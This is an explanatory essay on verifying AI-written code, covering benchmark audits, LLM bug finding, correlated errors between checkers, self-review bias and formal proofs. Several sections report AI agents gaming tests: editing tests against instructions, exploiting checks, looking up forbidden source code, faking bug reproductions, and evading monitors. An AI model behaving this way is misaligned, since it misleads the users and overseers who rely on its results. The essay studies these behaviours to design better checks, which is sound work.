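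OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit didn't examine the other 362 tasks, and the flawed tasks it found make up about 16 percent of all 500. Choosing tasks that a model often fails is also a poor way to find lenient tests, because a lenient test makes a task easier to pass.

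Some models pass unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes, so passing that test was evidence of memory more than of skill.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgements, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers identified 249. In some, the tests barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. This was the main problem in 9.4 percent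 of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the agents' review.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for.

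Another audit measured how often the tests were wrong. Datacurve, which produced DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-Bench Pro, drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each attempt solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 percent of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3 and 1.1 percent. Ding and colleagues report that the audit covered 789 SWE-Bench Pro attempts, and they describe the rejected solutions as judged reasonable, a slightly weaker claim than "correct".

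Datacurve had an interest in making its own benchmark look better, and its judge could be wrong. But OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only months earlier, also found serious problems in it.

Lenient tests may be more common than OpenAI's figures suggest. OpenAI's initial filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce fewer of those. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task was to let people register for an online forum with an invitation but no email address. Both of its tests supplied an email address, so a program that still required one would pass.

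For someone commissioning a program, a test that is too lenient is usually more dangerous than one that is too strict, because nobody has a reason to investigate when a bad program passes. When a good program fails, the agent or a developer sees the failure and can look into it, although the agent may respond by changing correct code. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that models trying to fix security faults sometimes added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

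Careful test writers can remove some of these errors before anyone uses the tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 program-copying tasks modelled on ProgramBench. Five models explore each original program and write tests, in up to 15 separate attempts. As in ProgramBench, every test must pass on the original and fail on a dummy program. The dummy is like a single, very large planted fault, so this check removes tests that any program would pass, but not tests that miss subtler mistakes.

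Vetto then removes duplicate tests, which would distort partial scores. Other agents examine each task for unfair tests and leaked information, and some try to earn a high score without doing the work. When an agent finds a problem, another agent repairs it and the task goes through the same check again. Human reviewers handle the ambiguous cases and decide which tasks to accept.

Having many models write the tests makes it more likely that one of them will try an unusual input, and the original program supplies the right answers. The clinic could easily have many models write its tests too, but it has no original program to compare with.

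### Finding faults when nobody supplies the answer

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) examines how well language models find logic bugs without such a reference. A logic bug is a place where a program breaks a rule for how it should behave, often one the developers never wrote down. The program usually keeps running and gives a wrong answer, so automated tools that look for crashes rarely detect the bug.

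*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that people had already found and fixed. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from a library for PNG images, and four from two compression programs. A model received the source code from before the fix and had to submit inputs to trigger the bug. The researchers ran each input on the old and repaired versions, and counted the bug as found if the results differed. This is differential testing with the repaired program as the oracle, but the model couldn't see or use that program during the search.

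They compared four methods:

- In code review, an agent reads the code, looks for places where it might break a rule, and tests its suspicions.
- In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that the code is correct, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug.
- In fuzzing, the model helps a fuzzer generate inputs.
- In symbolic execution, a program treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and tries to calculate which values would lead to a violation.

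Claude Mythos 5 tried each method three times on each bug. In one set of trials, it had to work out which rule the program was supposed to follow. In the other, the researchers gave it the rule that the bug broke.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
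| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

The simplest methods did best. Anthropic attributes this to language models being good at reading code, inferring what its author intended, and testing guesses about where it goes wrong. Code review and informal proofs use this ability directly. A fuzzer can try far more inputs, but it needs a rule for judging the outputs, and it has to reach the rare input that breaks the rule. Supplying the rule solved only the first problem, and fuzzing still found just one bug. In the symbolic execution trials with the rule supplied, the model identified 13 bugs by reading the code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two of them.

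Informal proofs found eight of the 21 bugs without the rule that the code broke and all 21 with it, so in 13 cases the model could find the bug once it knew what the code was meant to do. This is good evidence that a written specification helps whoever checks a program as well as whoever builds it. But it probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers knew each bug and could supply the one rule it broke. A real specification contains hundreds of rules and may omit the one that matters.

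The sample is also small, and 17 of the bugs come from two projects. SQLite has been fuzzed for years, so the bugs that fuzzers find easily may have been fixed long ago. Some of these public bugs may have been in a model's training data, but that would have helped with all four methods, so it doesn't easily explain why two methods did so much better. In separate testing, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in Apple's macOS, the Rust compiler and a safety checker inside Linux, which could not have been in any model's training data.

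Newer models find many more bugs in code review. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Even Mythos 5.2 missed six bugs in code it could read in full, so a review that finds nothing doesn't show that a program is correct.

A model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, and only one had to succeed. The count therefore doesn't show how many of its suspicions were false, and someone checking a new program has no repaired version to help tell the real bugs from the false ones. Materialize, a database company, used its existing test systems for this. Its *Finding Bugs using LLMs* reports that language models found hundreds of valuable bugs that the company's extensive tests had missed, and that many would have remained speculation without a way to reproduce them. The developers also had to check the reproductions,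 because Claude Code sometimes made a suspected bug appear by inserting code that changed how the program ran, which didn't show that the bug could occur in normal use.

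## Keeping the check independent of the builder

An agent can write tests for its own program, review its own code and report that everything works, but if it misunderstood the request, the tests, review and report can all be wrong for the same reason. A check adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent, meaning that the checker's mistakes and incentives are separate from the builder's.

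Independence can fail in two ways. The builder and the checker may share a mistake. For example, an agent that overlooks moved appointments will leave them out of both the clinic's program and its tests. The builder may also make the tests pass without doing what they were meant to check, which is called test gaming.

Fixing one problem may not fix the other. A second model can expose a mistake that the program and its tests share, but it won't stop an agent from gaming tests that the agent can read. Hiding the tests makes them much harder to game, but they can still omit a case such as moved appointments.

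### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, both miss it only 1 percent of the time. More generally, let $p$ be the probability that each checker misses the fault, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

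If each checker misses a fault 10 percent of the time ($p = 0.1$) and the correlation between their misses is $\rho = 0.5$, both miss it 5.5 percent of the time. The second checker therefore catches less than half of the faults the first one misses, whereas an independent checker would catch nine-tenths of them.

Adding more checkers may not help much if they all miss some of the same faults. Suppose one fault in twenty is invisible to every checker, and each checker independently misses about 5.3 percent of the rest. Each checker then misses about 10 percent of all faults. Two together miss 5.3 percent, and even a hundred would miss 5 percent. If the checkers' misses were fully independent, three with the same 10 percent miss rate would together miss 0.1 percent.

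### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming gave engineers a practical reason to study independence long before language models existed. In this method, several teams write the same program from the same specification, the finished programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The result should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

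*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

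Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Given how often each program failed, there would have been about 126 such inputs if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. A shared teacher doesn't explain the result either, because the common faults they had analysed appeared at both universities.

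Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. That would make an agent's own tests less reliable as a check, because the faults that remain after testing are the ones those tests can't detect.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion concerned only one application, with programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and Knight and Leveson said that voting might still be useful.

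In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input trial, 27 of the 48 never failed. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently.

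One agent-written program failed 10,469 times, which greatly raises the number of joint failures expected by chance, so the smaller excess doesn't mean that agents' failures are more independent than students'. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, there were 419 joint failures, where independence predicts about five.

Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs were built with different companies' tools or written in different programming languages. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

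Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But much of that gain came from outvoting the one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures each.

### How much a different model helps

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one set, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

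Multiple-choice questions represent programming poorly, because a program can be wrong in countless ways. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. They simulated majority votes among the programs and compared the improvement with what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44 percent of that improvement, while groups from a single model achieved 24 percent. Telling the same model to reason step by step or to try an unconventional approach made almost no difference.

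The corresponding share in the formula for two checkers is $1 - \rho$. If the figures carried over, adding a second checker would reduce missed faults from 10 percent to about 6 percent if it ran a different model, or about 7.8 percent if it ran the same one.

This is only a rough guide, because voting isn't the same as reviewing, the problems were short, and most of the models are now old. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that most of the models' programs failed badly. That was sensible for their purpose, but it probably makes the models look more independent than they are.

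It isn't clear whether better models will help. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite. The kind of task may explain the difference. In both cases, choosing another company's model gives some independence, but much less than one might expect from a different model.

### Tests written from faulty code

Agents often write tests after the code, and the code then influences which results they treat as correct. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured this effect in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), using 145 past changes to three large Python libraries. They planted faults in the changed code and kept only those that the libraries' own tests missed. They then gave a language model the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, and had it write a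 test for the changed lines. If the test failed, the model could revise it several times until it passed.

Depending on the library, 2.4 to 4.8 percent of the tests revealed the planted fault. Between 8 and 17 percent enforced it, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

A test that enforces a fault is worse than no test. It makes the wrong behaviour look intended, and when a developer repairs the code, the test fails, so the repair appears to have broken something. After several later changes to the libraries, 83 to 91 percent of these tests still enforced their faults.

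The procedure largely explains the result. When a new test fails, a developer has to ask whether the test or the code is wrong. The model in this experiment revised each test until the code passed, which assumes that the code is right. Many test-writing tools work this way, so on a new program they have the weakness that Leth described, in that their tests preserve the program's initial behavior even if it is wrong.

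*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same problem in a single function that compares two pieces of text. One version wrongly reported that they didn't match, and a model given that version wrote a test requiring that wrong answer. When given the repaired version, the model wrote a test requiring the opposite.

The obvious remedy is to write the tests from the specification, preferably before any code exists. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results from a description of the requirement without seeing the program. These expected results followed the requirement more closely than the program's behaviour. The experiment covered only ten bugs, and the researchers wrote the descriptions by hand after looking at the repairs, so they were probably clearer than a client's would be.

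The specification must not come from the code either. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a description generated from code is still derived from the code. This applies even when the test writer never sees the code and works only from an agent's plain-English summary of its finished program. If the program doesn't handle moved appointments, an accurate summary will leave them out too.

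Tests based on a specification share its gaps, even if they are written before the program. In the missile experiment with agents, some programs failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles. A test writer working from the same document could have interpreted it the same way as the agents that wrote those programs.

### Agents that review their own work

Another option is to have a model review the code. The easiest reviewer to use is the agent that wrote it, but that agent has the same blind spots it had when building and may also be too lenient.

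*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated code changes as more correct and less risky when the changes were their own. They were also more likely to approve insecure changes of their own, especially when the code appeared in an earlier turn of the same conversation.

Other experiments have found that models show little favouritism towards their own code when they don't know who wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between pairs of solutions to short programming problems. Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75 percent of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Claude's about 64 percent of the time. Much of the remaining difference came from a preference for documented code. When the researchers gave all the solutions a uniform style, no model showed a significant preference for its own. *Are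 LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes the general point that a model whose answers are better than other models' will often be right to prefer its own.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models are less willing than a newcomer to accept a correct fix to their own draft. The effect was weak or absent in four models. The task was to revise text according to rules that a computer could check, which left little room for a model to judge its own draft too favorably.

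These results are compatible if the reviewer is lenient mainly because the conversation shows that it wrote the code and why. Starting a fresh session would then remove most of the leniency with almost no extra work. But the reviewer would still be the same model, and would tend to overlook the same faults.

Song (2026) compared these arrangements directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews in a fresh session did only slightly better than reviews in the original conversation, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

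The choice of second reviewer mattered more. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent of the errors between them, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer and not from its independence, because two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did about as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than the original model.

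Song's study is small and has a single author, and its records of the same-model reviews leave out the models' raw output, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, it plausibly suggests that a weak reviewer isn't useful merely because it comes from another company. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

### How training can teach test gaming

A builder can share the checker's blind spots without trying to deceive anyone, but a builder that games the tests works to pass them rather than to write a correct program.

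Developers train coding models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more common. For programming tasks, the grader often runs tests. If an attempt passes the tests without doing the job, it gets the same score as a real solution, and training reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

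A model can learn from this either to do what the user wants or to do whatever the grader rewards. While the tests are accurate, both lead to the same behaviour, so a developer can't tell from good results which one the model has learned. The difference shows only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict artificially by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then received a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

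They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. With an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 40 percent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24 percent of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The model's behavior had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

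These versions of o3 hadn't gone through safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues linked it more directly to tests by examining versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted their behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to game tests therefore seems to teach a model something broader than specific ways to cheat.

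### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent has gamed a test, because an honest solution passes too. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. They told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

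One version of the tasks had a single altered expected answer. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of these impossible tasks when they were based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported faults. Some of those passes might have come from misplaced trust in the tests, since in many real projects the tests are more reliable than the description. In another version, two tests required different answers to the same question, so no program could pass both without cheating. GPT-5 still passed 54 percent. On short, self-contained problems with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9 percent.

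Some agents edited the tests despite a rule against it, and others wrote code that satisfied the checks without solving the problem. These are 2025 models, and rates vary a lot between models, but the behaviour hasn't disappeared. Højmark and colleagues note that METR, which helped develop MirrorCode, detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In early ProgramBench trials, models with internet access looked up the original program's source code even though the researchers had told them not to cheat.

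Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Clear instructions helped enormously on short problems. GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent under a loose instruction to 1 percent under a strict one. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the 54 percent figure already reflects strict instructions, and a looser version raised it only to 66 percent.
- Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the larger tasks from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
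- Making the tests read-only prevented agents from changing them, though not from writing code that exploited them.
- Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming almost to zero.

Agents also use failing tests to find honest mistakes, and they solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks when the tests were hidden. A sensible compromise is to give the builder some tests and withhold others for the final decision. Factory's system similarly kept its validator's cases from the agent that wrote the code.

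Withheld tests also lose their independence as the builder learns about them. If a user reports every hidden failure and lets the agent try again, each report reveals part of the test suite. After enough rounds, the agent could pass all the hidden tests and still have a faulty program. The final check should use tests that haven't guided any earlier repair.

Monitoring the agent is a weaker safeguard. Zhong and colleagues had other models read records of the gaming attempts. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the attempts on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger tasks, where an agent writes more code and can explain its choices more plausibly.

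### Why an agent's report isn't evidence

At the end of a long job, an agent usually writes a summary of what it built and how well it works. This summary is the least independent check, because the agent chooses what to mention.

An agent can sincerely report that its work meets a standard when it doesn't, because it has misjudged the standard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on two unpublished research questions. They completed all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both resulting papers. One recurring problem was that the agents misjudged how good a paper has to be.

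An agent's report is still useful as a list of claims to check. Someone else can easily verify "All 214 tests pass" by running the tests in a fresh environment and confirming that the agent didn't alter them. A claim like "The booking system is robust" can't be checked until somebody says what the system has to withstand.

### When everyone could check and nobody does

Dividing the work among several agents does not automatically make the check independent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams can end up checking less, even though each agent can look over the others' work.

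Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and spending more.

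With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, and only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

The manager had divided the program into eight parts, and the coders mostly kept to their own. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. They were also less likely to try to fix the problem when they found it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap.

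Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. The explanation fit less well on their other programming task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gaps on that task ranged from 3 to 17 points, and testing and repair consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that review within the team didn't reliably help, whether it was done by separate reviewers, by coders checking one another, or by the manager. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system didn't reliably help either, nor did a group chat. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file, worked better, although the benefit varied between models. The most reliable arrangement also included a safety document that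 the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

The sepsis task had no right answer, so a cheaper program that missed more patients wasn't necessarily incorrect. All the models were also versions of Claude. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many bugs a team would leave in an ordinary program. But the same thing could happen with correctness. Eight reviewers could each approve one part of a booking system without anyone trying to book a room.

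### How much independence each remedy buys

The remedies separate different things, so no single ranking fits every project.

| Remedy | What it separates from the builder | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh session | The reviewer's view of the earlier conversation | The reviewer has the same blind spots |
| A different, equally capable model | Some of the blind spots | Both models stumble on the same hard parts |
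| Tests written from the specification before the code | The expected answers | The specification is wrong or incomplete |
| Tests withheld from the builder | The builder's chance to aim at them | The test writer makes the builder's mistake |
| A named agent responsible for the whole program | Nothing, but somebody is more likely to check | The named agent has the same blind spots |

The best available estimate is that checking with a different model gives a little under half the benefit of a truly independent checker in guarding against shared mistakes, and checking with another copy of the builder's model gives about a quarter. Withholding the tests from the builder is much more effective against gaming than watching the builder or trusting its report.

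The clinic could combine several of these remedies cheaply. The manager would first approve the specification. A capable model from another company would then write tests from it before any code existed, and the builder would never see some of them. Somebody other than the builder would run the tests on the finished program. None of these experiments measured all the remedies together, so it isn't known how far their benefits add up. Every test would also still depend on the specification the manager approved.

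## Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The specification must be written in a language with exact rules of meaning, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only some of them. A proof is also equally good whoever wrote it, while the value of a test suite depends on who wrote it and what the program's builder knew about it.

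The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, wherever the proof came from. An agent can submit hundreds of failed attempts, or even try to cheat, without making an accepted proof any weaker. The best-known checkers are part of larger tools called proof assistants, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, the language Anthropic's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem.

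### The clinic's rule as a theorem

Let $S$ be the clinic's schedule, meaning all the bookings the program has accepted. Each booking $b$ has a room $r(b)$, a start time $s(b)$ and an end time $e(b)$. Of any two bookings for one room, one must end before the other starts, or at the moment it starts:

$$\text{for all } a \neq b \text{ in } S:\quad r(a) = r(b) \;\Rightarrow\; e(a) \le s(b) \ \text{ or } \ e(b) \le s(a)$$

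A schedule that satisfies this rule is clash-free. Suppose the program starts with an empty schedule and takes requests one at a time. It runs the `can_book` function on each request and adds the request only if the function returns True. The proof that the schedule always stays clash-free is short:

1. The empty schedule is clash-free, because it doesn't contain two bookings.
2. If the schedule is clash-free and the program refuses a request, the schedule doesn't change, so it is still clash-free.
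3. If the program accepts a request, the function has compared it with every booking in the schedule and found no clash. The old bookings don't clash with one another either, so the new schedule is clash-free.
4. The schedule is therefore clash-free after any number of requests.

A proof checker would accept the third step only with an additional proof about the function's loop. This proof must show that, for every $k$, if the loop has checked the first $k$ bookings without returning False, none of them clashes with the request. Programmers call a statement like this a loop invariant.

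If the agent had compared only the starting times, whoever was writing the proof would get stuck at the third step. This is why failed proofs are a good way to find bugs.

### Useless programs that satisfy the rule

A program that refuses every booking satisfies the rule, just as it would pass a property-based test for double bookings. Its schedule is always empty, so the first two steps are a complete proof, and the checker would accept it. The remedy is the same as for the tests, a second rule that the program must accept any request that doesn't clash. If $q$ is the request and $S'$ is the schedule afterwards, then

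$$\text{if } q \text{ clashes with no booking in } S, \text{ then } S' = S \cup \{q\}$$

These two rules still allow a program that responds to a clash by deleting the earlier booking and accepting the new one. Its schedule is always clash-free, and it accepts every request that doesn't clash, but patients lose their rooms to whoever books last. A third rule has to require that $S' = S$ when the request clashes. The second and third rules together imply the first, which was the clinic's original rule and is only a small part of the full specification. Moved and cancelled appointments need rules of their own.

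A proof rules out only the programs that break the specification, so before trusting a proof, it helps to ask which obviously wrong programs would also satisfy the specification.

Professional specifications can have the same weakness. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small list library with a function that adds an item to a list. The first specification required only that the function leave some list in memory, which didn't have to be related to the original. The function provably met this specification, but the specification was too weak to show how long the list was afterwards. The improved version, which is also provable, requires the result to be the old list with the new item at the front.

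A specification can also assume too much. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which a model had to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45. The model's translation required $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false step became provable.

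An agent rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to weaken the theorem it has to prove, just as an agent rewarded for passing tests has a reason to game them. Developers can prevent this by setting the theorem in advance and using a separate tool to confirm that the agent proved that exact theorem. Axiom, a company that builds proof-writing agents, does this with a Lean tool called the comparator. It still has people review the specification, because the comparator can't detect a theorem that was wrong from the start.

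### Twenty person-years for one kernel

Researchers verified useful programs long before language models could help. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof shows that the code does what its specification requires on every input. Building seL4 took about two person-years, and verifying it took about twenty. By 2009 the proof was 200,000 lines long. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that this amounted to 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code.

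CompCert is a C compiler, first verified in 2005. Its central theorem is that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

CompCert also gave researchers a rare chance to see whether proof prevents bugs in practice. For "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr ran randomly generated programs through many compilers, including CompCert. Every other compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code. In about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they found no such errors in its verified part, though they did find some in parts the proof didn't cover.

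Few companies followed these examples. Kleppmann's explanation is that bugs in most software cost less than a proof would, partly because users, not developers, bear the cost of the bugs. Tools that searched for proofs automatically were also too brittle for whole programs, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), because a minor edit to the code could break a working proof.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

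Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reports a joint project with Theorem, a formal verification company, that used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Most libraries don't have a formal specification, and writing one for each would have been slow, so the project used something the libraries already had.

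All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Each therefore has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that receives bytes and passes them to the library. The project turned the harness into a theorem that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory error and no failed internal check.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

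1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one executable for RISC-V, a family of processors with a simple, openly published instruction set. It adds checks that turn invalid uses of memory into crashes.
2. Software combines the executable with a mathematical description of RISC-V processors and of how Linux runs a program, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of the theorem for a particular library by hand.
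3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, the software generates a new theorem for the repaired version, and Claude proves that instead.

The last step gives the agent an obvious way to cheat, since it could "repair" a library by removing whatever was hard to prove. The project therefore penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and kept a record of every change for auditing.

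Claude found hundreds of bugs while completing proofs for 239 harnesses. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, so a fuzzer would probably never have found them. One of these was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical proof has 600,000 lines for an executable with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. No person could review that much, but nobody needs to, because the checker verifies them. The work took a few weeks, but computation was still expensive enough that Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that have to improve.

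Some harnesses check for more than crashes, for example that a file is unchanged after the library compresses and decompresses it, and then the theorem covers that as well. OpenNET reports that, in separate work, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could have been wrong, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the rest were known unusual cases.

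### What the no-crash proofs leave out

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the results don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Each theorem concerns a program that does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and contains all its library code in one file. Most everyday software shares library files with other programs, and much of it runs several tasks at once. Claude also couldn't prove some of the targets.

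Lim and colleagues raise a more serious objection. A harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, so the proof covers only that series. Their example is an invented library that reads a file in pieces. Its harness opens a file, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. The library is supposed to stop at the end of the data, but it compares the size of each request with the length of the whole file instead of with what remains.

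With a single read, the two are the same, so the harness never crashes and the theorem is true. But programs often read files in pieces. Suppose another program reads a 64-byte file in two 40-byte pieces. The second read starts at byte 40 and takes 40 more bytes, although only 24 remain, so it runs 16 bytes past the end into memory that may hold something else.

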